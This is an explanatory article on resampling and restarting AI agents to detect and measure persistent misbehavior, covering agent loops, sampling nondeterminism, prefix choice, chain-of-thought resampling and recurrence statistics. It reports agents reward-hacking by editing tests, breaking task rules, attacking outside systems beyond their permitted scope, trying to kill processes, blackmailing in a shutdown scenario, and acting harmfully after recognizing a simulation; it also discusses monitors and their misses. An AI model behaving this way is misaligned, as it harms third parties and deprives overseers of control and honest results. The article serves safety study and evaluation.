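# Resampling and restarting AI agents to detect and contain persistent misbehavior

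## What a restart erases and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it read files, run commands and call other services until it finishes a task. Agents sometimes misbehave. For example, a coding agent may tamper with the tests that check its work. Its operators can then return to the point just before the tampering and have the same model continue again, or they can discard the whole attempt and restart the agent. If the misbehavior doesn't recur, it may have been a fluke, or its cause may have been in the discarded material. Misbehavior that does recur may be caused by something the restart left in place.

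A restart does not change the model's weights, the trained numbers that define the model and are the same in every running copy. The hard question about the technique is therefore whether restarting an agent can contain misbehavior that originates in the weights. In April 2025, Redwood Research's *Ctrl-Z* proposed taking extra samples of an agent's actions as a safeguard and reported gains over earlier methods in its tests.

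### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, the harness, assembles a text from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. This text, called the context, is all that the model reads before it acts. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the request and its result to the context, and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

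Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the loop a compact notation. At step $k$ the model receives a context $C_k$ and generates a response $G_k$, and the environment returns a result $R_k$. In a harness that only ever appends,

$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k,$$

where $\oplus$ joins texts end to end. A run is the whole sequence, from the first instruction to the last response. The part of it up to some chosen step is a prefix.

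Codex does not rely on any record of the run being kept on the model's side between steps. Each request is stateless, in Bolin's term, and carries the full history, so once the operators discard the context, the model retains nothing from the run. Discarding only the context leaves the environment state in place, including any changes the agent made through tool calls. This state covers everything outside the context that the agent can read or change, such as files, memory stores, outside services and messages already sent. It often includes a coding agent's main output, which Bolin notes is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine.

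A new run also does not start with an empty context. Codex fills the first context with user instructions from several sources, and if an earlier run could edit one of those sources, text it wrote can reach the new run before the model acts. When a long run outgrows the context window, the maximum length that the model can process in one call, Codex replaces the history with a shorter compaction summary and continues. This frees space but is not a restart, because the summary is made from the old context.

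The same context can lead to different actions because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the sampling software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token and should in theory produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 different answers from one model that was sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

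The cause was rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which changes with the load from other users. After the laboratory installed routines that fix the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) extended the method to temperatures above zero by giving each request a seed, a number that determines the random draws. Someone who wants fresh samples from such a server has to vary the seed.

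Small differences grow in an agent's run because every token becomes part of the context for the tokens after it. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks and found that repeated runs of the same agent typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework, before the wording differed slightly at the 94th. One run then searched a single file, inserted its patch in the wrong place and broke the program, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

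### Four sources of a misbehaving act

The example throughout is a coding agent that is told to make a program's failing tests pass and edits the tests instead of fixing the code. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose.

Honest agents often change tests, so a changed test is not enough to show misbehavior. The agent in this example should count as misbehaving if its edited tests pass while the original tests still fail on its code. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,259 performance fixes by coding agents, 37% of the fixes changed a test file, mostly to add test cases. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps of agent work for edited tests that passed where the originals failed, for assertions (the lines that state what a test checks) missing from existing test files, and for markers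 that make the software skip a test. Agents had removed 101 assertion lines, but in no case did the edited tests pass while the originals failed. The tasks asked for new tests, so this result is weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it is stuck on a failing one.

If an agent does this, chance in sampling may be the whole explanation. The model may have given the edit a 2% probability at that point, and this run happened to draw it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) show how unevenly rule-breaking can occur across runs with the same settings. They ran six pairings of agent harness and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, with the same prompt, data and budget, and nothing carried over between runs. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on a labelled file reserved for evaluation. The number of violating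 runs per pairing ranged from zero to five. Even with the worst pairing, a single run had about a nine in ten chance of being compliant.

The context may have made the edit likely. By step 40, it might include a dozen failed repairs, or earlier reasoning in which the model called the test outdated. The harness also adds its instructions and tool descriptions to the context. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's data, one model broke the rules in five of 52 runs under one harness and in none of 52 under another. This difference is consistent with the harness influencing the model's behavior, but the counts are so small that it could be due to chance.

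A restart also leaves the environment state in place. The repository may contain a note permitting changes to the tests, or a test that an earlier run left half rewritten. The task itself also stays the same. If the test contradicts the specification, no correct code can pass it, and an agent told to make it pass has few ways to do so without misbehaving.

The remaining source of misbehavior is the weights. Training may have left the model inclined to edit tests that block its progress, in any repository and regardless of what it has read so far.

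In one sense every act comes from the weights, since they turn each context into probabilities, but a statement that holds for all acts cannot tell one cause from another. "Driven by the weights" needs a narrower meaning: the behavior is likely in fresh contexts across a whole class of tasks. To apply this, an investigator first names a class $T$, such as repair jobs in many different repositories where one test fails and a correct fix exists. For each task $t$ in the class, let $q(t)$ be the probability that a run with a new context and a clean environment contains the act. The weights drive the act if $q(t)$ exceeds a stated threshold for most of the tasks in $T$. The average,

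$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} q(t),$$

is the model's propensity for the act over that class.

The spread of $q(t)$ matters along with the average. An average propensity of 0.2 can mean that the agent misbehaves one time in five in every repository, or that it always misbehaves in one repository out of five and never in the others. The second pattern would suggest that something in that repository triggers the misbehavior.

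The definition also excludes tendencies that appear only late in a run. A model might rarely edit tests in a fresh context but often edit them after forty failed repairs, and its training may be part of the cause. A restart suppresses such a tendency only until the new run has accumulated as many failures as the old one.

### Transient and repeatable faults

Software operators were retrying failed operations long before there were AI agents. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) proposed an explanation for why this often works. He distinguished "Bohrbugs", which recur on every retry, from "Heisenbugs", which disappear when the program restarts from a clean state because they depend on a rare device fault or unlucky timing. He conjectured that testing and months of use remove most Bohrbugs from production software, so the remaining faults are mostly transient.

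Gray had one experiment to support this. He examined the error logs of the spooler, a program made up of several processes, on several dozen systems. When a process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. The retry failed for one of the 132 software faults.

Gray's rule can misclassify an agent's misbehavior because a sampled model is random by design. For Gray, a retry worked because the conditions around the program had shifted slightly, but a model at the same prefix can act differently when nothing around it has changed. Suppose the weights give an agent a 30% chance of editing the tests in any fresh run. A single retry would then avoid the edit seven times out of ten, and under Gray's rule the act would count as transient, although its cause lies in the weights, which all the retries share. Gray's faults were also easier to detect, because his processes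 checked themselves and stopped when they found an error, while an agent that has rewritten a test can report success.

Gray also described a problem that applies almost unchanged to agents. In the simplest of the designs he discussed, the backup process woke up "with amnesia" about what its partner had been doing, and the database stayed in whatever mess the failure had left. His remedy was the transaction, a group of changes that the system can undo as a whole, so that the backup begins from the state before the failed operation. An agent restarted with an empty context likewise has no memory of the previous run, but the workspace stays as that run left it until someone restores it.

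### Four ways to run the agent again

"Restarting" can mean two different operations. A fresh-context restart runs the same model again with an empty context, to which the harness adds the starting instructions. A full reset does this and also restores the environment state to a known clean copy. Operators can instead keep the old context and either resample, which draws a new continuation from the same model at the same prefix, or give that prefix to a different model. In the table, "rules out" means that the act does not need the source in question, and "keeps returning" means that the act recurs in a large share of many repeats.

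| Operation | What stays the same | What changes | If the act keeps returning, this rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample at a prefix | Weights, context, environment state | The random draw | Chance | Context, environment state, weights |
| Fresh-context restart on the same workspace | Weights, starting instructions, environment state as the run left it | The draw; everything the run added to its context | Chance; the accumulated context | Starting instructions, environment state, weights |
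| Full reset | Weights, starting instructions, the task in its clean state | The draw; the accumulated context; whatever the run left behind | Chance; the accumulated context; leftovers in the environment | Starting instructions, the task itself, weights |
| Another model from the same prefix | Context, environment state | The weights; the draw | A tendency peculiar to the first model | Context, environment state, a tendency that both models share |

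Suppose the coding agent edits the test at step 40. Its operators resample that step fifty times and see the edit in 45 of the samples, which rules out chance. They then start fifty new runs in the same workspace. If only three of these end in an edited test, something in the first forty steps of the original run, such as the repeated failed repairs, was probably responsible. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a new run may fix the bug early and then have no reason to edit the test.

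If forty of the fifty new runs edit the test, the operators restore the repository from a clean copy and repeat the runs. If the edits stop, something the first run left behind caused them, perhaps a half-rewritten test or a note to later runs.

If the agent still edits the test after a reset, the cause could be the starting instructions, the task or the weights. Giving the original prefix to another model narrows this down a little. If that model also edits the test, the situation is enough to produce the edit in more than one model, though both may have learned the same habit in training. If it repairs the code instead, the first model's weights made a difference at that point. Resetting the same repository again cannot separate these possible causes, because it changes none of them. Operators have to vary the instructions and the repository, and count how often the edit appears from a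 clean start across the whole class of tasks.

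## How to draw repeated samples from one point in a run

The coding agent's operators need three things to resample its edit at step 40: a saved copy of the run up to that step, a way to let the model act again from there, and a rule for deciding which continuations count as misbehavior. They should write the rule before reading the continuations, because otherwise they may shape it around what they have seen.

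### From a saved run to a count

In the running example, a script can apply the rule by running both the edited and the original tests on the agent's code. The rule must also set how far each continuation runs, since an agent that leaves the tests alone in its next action may still edit them ten actions later. It should cover failed attempts, such as an edit the file system blocks, and continuations that crash. Excluding crashed continuations from the count is harmless only if they would have misbehaved as often as the rest.

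To sample only the model's next action, operators can send it the saved prefix a hundred times without executing the commands it returns. Longer continuations also require tool results. The best way to provide them is to run each continuation from a snapshot of the whole machine taken at that point, including its files, databases and running processes. Operators without a snapshot can start from a clean copy and execute the recorded commands again, which works if those commands give the same results each time. They can also have a language model invent the tool results, as Anthropic did in a 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security exercises. Each continuation needs its own copy of the environment, because in a shared one it may encounter changes made by an earlier continuation, such as a rewritten test.

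Each sample should use the same model version, standing instructions, tool descriptions, temperature and reasoning limit as the original run. The top-p setting should match too, though it is easy to overlook. It restricts each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given share. With top-p at 0.95, a token with a 2% probability may fall outside that set. If the edit depends on that token, the operators will measure a rate of zero even though the model would sometimes make the edit under other settings.

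Published studies typically draw between eight and a hundred continuations per prefix, too few to catch an act with a probability of one in ten thousand. Importance sampling is a way around this. The investigator draws pieces of reasoning $z_i$ from a source $q$ that often leads to the act, lets the model continue from each, and corrects for the unfair start:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}\,x_i .$$

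Here $p(z_i)$ is the probability that the model would have written $z_i$ unaided, and $x_i$ is 1 if the continuation contains the act and 0 if it doesn't. EleutherAI, a research group, built such a source by training a copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and having the copy write the reasoning. The resulting estimates were too low by orders of magnitude early in the original model's training. Such estimates are too low when the source rarely produces the reasoning that would actually lead the model to the act.

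Scoring is simple when a script can do it, but deciding whether an email amounts to a threat takes judgment, and researchers usually give that task to another language model. This grader's errors matter most when the act is rare. For example, a grader that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will flag 39% of samples when the true rate is 40%. When the true rate is 2%, it will flag 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

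A person should read a random sample of both the continuations the grader passed and those it flagged, without knowing which prefix each came from. Anthropic's researchers read flagged outputs but could not verify every classification. They trusted comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a badly calibrated grader distorts comparisons less.

### Where to cut the run

The choice of prefix can change the result more than any of these settings. Take some invented rates for the coding agent. It edits the tests in 8% of continuations from the start of the task, in 40% of those that begin just after a repair has failed a test, and in 96% of those that begin after it has written down a plan to change the test. All three figures describe the same model with the same weights. They are compatible because the rate at any prefix is an average of the rates a little later in the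 run:

$$r(h)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid h)\,r(h\oplus s).$$

In this formula, $h$ is the prefix, $s$ is a possible next stretch of text, including tool results, and $r(h)$ is the probability that a continuation from $h$ contains the act. If the agent writes the plan after 40% of failed repairs, and edits the tests in just under 3% of the remaining cases, the rate after a failed repair is 40%. If one fresh run in five includes a failed repair and the others never edit the tests, the rate from the start is 0.2 × 40%, or 8%.

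An investigator who starts from an incident is working from a biased selection of runs. In this example, only a fifth of all runs include a failed repair, but every run that ends in an edited test does, and nearly every run that ends that way also contains the written plan. Resampling from a point shortly before the edit therefore almost guarantees a high rate. The 96% mostly measures whether the model follows its own plan, and is little evidence of how often it would form one.

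*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents' reasoning. It added a sentence to each of 240 unfinished pieces of reasoning, asserting that the agent's second choice was the correct one. The more probable the agent's eventual action already was, the less effect the sentence had, with a rank correlation of −0.42. The correlation shrank to −0.18 after controlling for where in the reasoning the sentence was added.

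Anthropic found a similar effect over whole actions when it replayed parts of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed it.

Moving the cut by a single tool result can change the model's most likely next step. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models on tool calls that had just failed, holding the rest of the run fixed. The failed call was the most likely next step on none of the test items before the failure was added to the context, and on a large share of them afterward.

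The rate of misbehavior doesn't always rise as the resampling point gets closer to the original act. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic resampled five turns from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. The model acted outside its permitted environment in roughly 74 to 89% of the earlier resamples, depending on what evidence the researchers had edited into the transcript, and in about 45% of the later ones.

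Operators who want to know how often to expect the edit in this job should cut at the start of the task. To find out what set it off, they can resample just before and just after each action and look for the largest jump. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, did this with OpenAI's o3. They define the importance of an action $A_i$ as

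$$E[m\mid x,A_0,\dots,A_i]-E[m\mid x,A_0,\dots,A_{i-1}],$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $m$ is the outcome they measure. The model had to beat a strong program at tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, and it could buy a hint or cheat. The researchers drew 20 continuations from each side of every action in four runs.

In the runs where o3 cheated, the most influential action was an early attempt to read its opponent's source code. The attempt returned only an error, so o3 learned nothing useful, but it was more likely to cheat afterwards. When o3 went straight to a practice game instead, the share of continuations that chose the hint over cheating rose from about 0.5 to 0.8. The sample was only four runs, and GPT-5 did not show the effect, but the result illustrates that the step with the most influence on misbehavior can come long before it.

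### OpenAI's replay of misbehaving deployments

OpenAI used replays in deciding whether to resume using an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The company's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by acting outside the limits OpenAI had set. OpenAI paused the model's use, trained it further, and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause it.

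OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of internal deployment environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss low severity. In one miss, the model's shell commands were hanging and it tried to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI restored limited access after the tests and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

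OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model may not repeat the same misaligned action in a replay, because of randomness and because the environments could not be reconstructed perfectly. If the action doesn't appear, the further training may have removed it, the model may have avoided it by chance, or the rebuilt environment may lack whatever provoked it. Distinguishing these explanations would require replaying the old model in the same rebuilt environments. OpenAI reports neither counts nor such a comparison. Its replay is better evidence about the monitor, which could be scored on whatever misbehavior did occur, than about how often the original actions recur.

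### Resampling inside the written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they act. Researchers who run an open model themselves can cut this text after any sentence to study which part of the reasoning produced an action, which a cut between two actions cannot show. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Thought Anchors* on ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they drew 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, then compared the final answers.

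Often the model simply writes the same thing again in slightly different words, and a comparison with such a continuation reveals nothing about the sentence. The measure they call counterfactual importance leaves these cases out:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is the one the model writes in its place. $A_{S_i}$ and $A'_{S_i}$ are the outcomes with and without the original, and the sign $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning, according to a program that compares them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of outcomes have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than sentences in which it carried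 out calculations. The analysis left out the late part of each trace, where more than 98% of resamples already gave the same answer.

Removing a sentence does not necessarily remove its idea. If you remove the coding agent's remark that a test "looks outdated", the agent may write three sentences later that the test no longer matches the specification. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) therefore added a measure of resilience. The procedure resamples from the sentence's position and searches the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, the idea has returned, and the procedure resamples again from where it reappeared. Resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives.

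A combined measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only those continuations in which the idea never comes back:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i:\;T_j\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a blackmail scenario that Anthropic researchers had published earlier in 2025. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and reads that the company will wipe it at five o'clock and that the executive in charge is hiding an affair. Macar's team took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models in the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They drew 100 continuations per sentence at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the responses into six classes, ranging from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

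Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" were the easiest to remove, even though they look like the obvious motive. They lasted about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With just two outcomes and a base rate of 40%, a divergence of this size would correspond to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan for the blackmail scored higher, whereas the simpler measure had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence.

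Part of the high score for plans may come from how it is measured. A model that never writes anything like a plan to threaten the executive will rarely go on to threaten him, so keeping only the continuations without such a plan also selects for ones that end differently. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way. But it concerns only what the models write, and Macar and colleagues present it as a null finding that does not settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

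They also compared ways of changing a chain of thought. Sentences of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the blackmail rate when the researchers wrote them by hand or copied them from another context. The effects were much larger when the researchers continued from a sentence with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point, and for some targets the blackmail disappeared. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) likewise found that nine open models mostly recovered from foreign text in their reasoning and still solved their problems, though less reliably when the text came early. If an investigator edits a prefix by hand and sees no change, the result may therefore show only that awkward insertions have little effect on the model.

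Anthropic's assessment extends resampling to newer and more capable models. In one incident, an internal research model attacked outside systems, recognized the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic resampled from that point, running each continuation for up to ten actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of them, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 120 actions in about half of runs. If its choices were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

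The model stopped every time when a sentence placed at the start of its reasoning said that the situation was real, and never when the sentence said it was a simulation. With a neutral sentence, the rate was 14%. Inserted sentences can therefore have large effects when they settle a fact that the decision depends on, even if general expressions of doubt do not.

Anthropic also gave the incident prefixes to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both generally chose less aggressive actions than the original models, although Opus 5 did worse on the internal model's transcript. Both were continuing another model's history, usually for a single turn, and Anthropic cautions that the results may not predict how either would behave from the start.

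### Where a replay departs from the run

Some tool results cannot be reproduced. A website changes, a package index offers a newer version, or a process that timed out on a busy machine finishes on a quiet one. The original result may have caused the misbehavior. The internal model in Anthropic's assessment worked on its assigned target until the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and it began looking elsewhere only after that. A replay with a working target would omit the shutdown that led to the misbehavior. Operators can catch some of these differences by running the recorded commands again and comparing the results with the log.

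Simulated tools carry a different risk, because the model may recognize them. In Anthropic's simulated reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same claim about the real internet. The rate of harmful actions in a simulation therefore can't show whether a model that correctly identifies the simulation would hold back on a live system or claim that it was simulated too and act anyway.

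The saved prefix may also be incomplete. Providers of closed models often show only a summary of the reasoning, and Kroiz, Singh and colleagues had to cut between actions because the services they used did not let them resume a partial output. If the coding agent wrote its plan in reasoning that the log omits, operators who replay the log will think they are sampling after the plan, where the invented rate was 96%. But the model will have only the failed test to work from, so the operators may measure a rate closer to 40% and could easily mistake the drop for an improvement.

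Live tools avoid the problems of simulation but let the agent do real damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one security exercise 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations (AISI incident report, 2026). Repeated sampling multiplies such harm. At a rate of 8%, a hundred continuations would produce about eight harmful acts. Operators can prevent this by intercepting every call that leaves the test machine, but they then have to supply the responses themselves, and the model may notice that the responses are fake.

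## What a recurrence rate can and cannot show

The recurrence rate is the share of resamples or restarted runs in which a defined misbehavior appears again. If $k$ of $n$ samples contain the misbehavior, the estimated rate is $k/n$. The count $k$ follows a binomial distribution if the samples are independent and all have the same probability $p$ of containing the misbehavior. Repeated samples from a single saved prefix normally meet both conditions.

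In one replayed security incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, counted 3 samples out of 25 in which the model went on with an attack. The estimate is 12%, but 25 samples leave a wide margin. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the probability $p_L$ at which three or more acts would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper end $p_U$ is the probability at which three or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

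$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025.$$

If the misbehavior recurs in 3 of 25 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true recurrence rate runs from about 2.5% to 31%. If it recurs in 30 of 250, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to roughly 8% to 17%.

When none of the 25 samples contains the act, only the upper limit on the rate matters. Solving $(1-p)^{25}=0.05$ for the rate $p$ gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 11%. For a larger number of samples $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$.

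Small counts also make comparisons weak. Suppose operators add a warning to the prefix and the count falls from 3 of 25 to 0 of 25. If the warning had no effect, the three samples containing the act would all land in the first group by chance about 12% of the time.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for differences between the replay and the original run or for the grader's mistakes. Adding graders may not reduce those mistakes much. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found that language models judging the same items were mostly right or wrong together, and that the error of their majority vote stayed about the same as the group grew.

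### What an average hides

Two coding agents can have the same 10% average propensity to edit the tests across a hundred repair tasks. The first might have a 10% chance of editing them on every task, while the second might always edit them on the same ten tasks and never on the other ninety.

The difference appears when the operators rerun a task on which the agent has just edited the tests. The first agent edits them again 10% of the time, and the second always does. Restarting is therefore a reasonable remedy for the first agent but doesn't help with the second.

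Bad runs come disproportionately from tasks with high rates, which is why the second run differs from the first. If $q$ is a task's rate from a clean start and $\mu$ is the average of $q$ over all tasks, the chance of a second bad run on the same task is

$$P(\text{bad again}\mid\text{bad})=\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}=\mu+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mu}.$$

The first agent's $q$ does not vary, so the formula gives 10%. The second agent's $q$ has a variance of 0.09, so the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9, or 100%.

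Most agents will fall somewhere between the two. Statisticians often describe the spread of $q$ with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and the smaller the sum $a+b$, the more tasks sit near 0% or 100%. With binomial counts on top, this is the beta-binomial model. After $k$ bad runs out of $n$ on one task, the chance that the next run is bad is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n},\qquad\text{which after a single bad run is}\qquad\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}.$$

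With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, this comes to 1.1/2, or 55%. With $a=10$ and $b=90$, it comes to 11/101, or about 11%. The average rate is 10% in both cases. After ten clean runs of a task, the expected rate on that task drops to 0.9% in the first case but only to 9.1% in the second.

Operators can measure this persistence without fitting a distribution by running each task twice and checking how often, when one run is bad, the other is too. Over a hundred tasks, the agent with the even 10% rate would produce, on average, one task with two bad runs and 18 with one. The agent that always fails on ten tasks would produce ten with two and none with one.

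Coding performance shows strong persistence of this kind. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. GPT-4.1 failed about 40% of its runs overall, but after one failure its next attempt at the same problem would fail about 87% of the time, according to a beta distribution fitted to its results. Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks, and one agent still solved 15.5% of its tasks five times out of five. Its average success rate was 34.4%, and if it had had that same chance of solving every task, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them all five times.

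Misbehavior may cluster more or less tightly than success at solving problems. Somewhat closer evidence comes from *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), which tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. If the average rate had applied to every prompt, practically all of them would have produced an unsafe response within 150 tries.

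Grading errors may explain part of the rise to 1,554, since the grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses. Over 150 responses per prompt, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would flag about a quarter of harmless prompts at least once. A count of prompts that ever fail is therefore much more sensitive to grading errors than an average is.

The beta model is less reliable when $a$ and $b$ are far below 1, because small errors in the measured variance then change the fit considerably. Zhou and colleagues fitted it on half of their problems and used it to predict the share of the other half that a model would pass five times out of five. The prediction missed by 7.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.7 for simply reusing the share from the first half. For an individual task, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead gives each prompt its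 own beta distribution, updated only by that prompt's counts, and uses the remaining uncertainty to choose which prompt to sample next. This method needed fewer samples than spreading them evenly across prompts.

### Samples that come in clusters

Suppose the operators draw five samples from each of 20 prefixes and find the act in 12 of the 100. If they treat the samples as independent, the exact interval is about 6% to 20%. But a second sample from a prefix they have already tried adds less to what they know about the agent in general than a sample from a new prefix would. For $n$ samples in groups of $m$, with a correlation $\rho$ inside each group, the effective number of samples is

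$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The correlation is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prefixes. It is 0 when all prefixes have the same rate, and 1 when the act always follows some prefixes and never follows the rest. At $\rho=0.5$, the 100 samples are equivalent to $100/(1+4\times0.5)$, or about 33, independent samples. Four acts in 33 samples is still 12%, but the interval now runs from about 3% to 28%.

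In the beta model, $\rho=1/(a+b+1)$, so the agent with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$ has a correlation of 0.5. This persistence raises its chance of a second bad run to 55% and cuts the value of the hundred samples to a third.

Zhou and colleagues measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on their coding problems. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found a wider range, 0.304 to 0.774, for models with web search on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tools. They ran each question 64 times. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where 6.6% of its attempts were correct. Even there, if one attempt at a question is correct, the next has about a 35% chance of also being correct.

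For a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to try more tasks and repeat each one less. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as differences between repeats. Dividing the runs among 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68%. Running each task only once, however, makes it impossible to measure the correlation. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task.

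The correction for clustering matters only when generalizing beyond the sampled tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' data, an interval that ignored the clusters was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 problems in the sample. A company whose agent performs the same 20 jobs every night can reasonably repeat those jobs and use the narrower interval.

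Actions within one run are even more correlated than runs of the same task. For example, AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten security-exercise runs, 19 in total, and most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Treating them as 19 independent events would greatly overstate the evidence about the model's general rate, so it is safer to count runs.

### From recurrence to propensity

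In the running example, the coding agent edits the tests in 45 of 50 resamples at step 40, which gives an exact interval of 78% to 97%. Editing the tests is clearly likely at that prefix. But the rate depends on both the model and the prefix, so it does not by itself show that the model has a stable propensity to edit tests.

The fifty samples provide little information about other tasks because they all share one prefix. By the clustering formula, if $\rho=0.5$, they are worth only about two independent samples from the wider class of tasks. More samples from the same prefix would barely help, since the effective sample size can never exceed $1/\rho$.

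Because a propensity holds only for a stated class of situations, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) fixes a reference distribution over prompts before estimating how often severe responses occur. Investigators who start from an incident instead reach each task with a probability proportional to its rate of misbehavior, so the average rate they measure is $E[q^2]/E[q]$, which is also the probability of a second bad run. For the agent with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, they would measure 55% on average, although its propensity over the class is 10%. This bias comes from the choice of task, so it remains even if they leave the original incident out of the count and start every rerun from the beginning of the task with a clean environment.

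The same caution applies to a figure from Anthropic's own analysis of the Mythos 5 incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model started the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. A gap this large suggests that the weights made a difference at that point. But the point comes from a run in which Mythos 5 attacked, and replays starting from a point in one of the other models' worst runs might have ranked the models differently.

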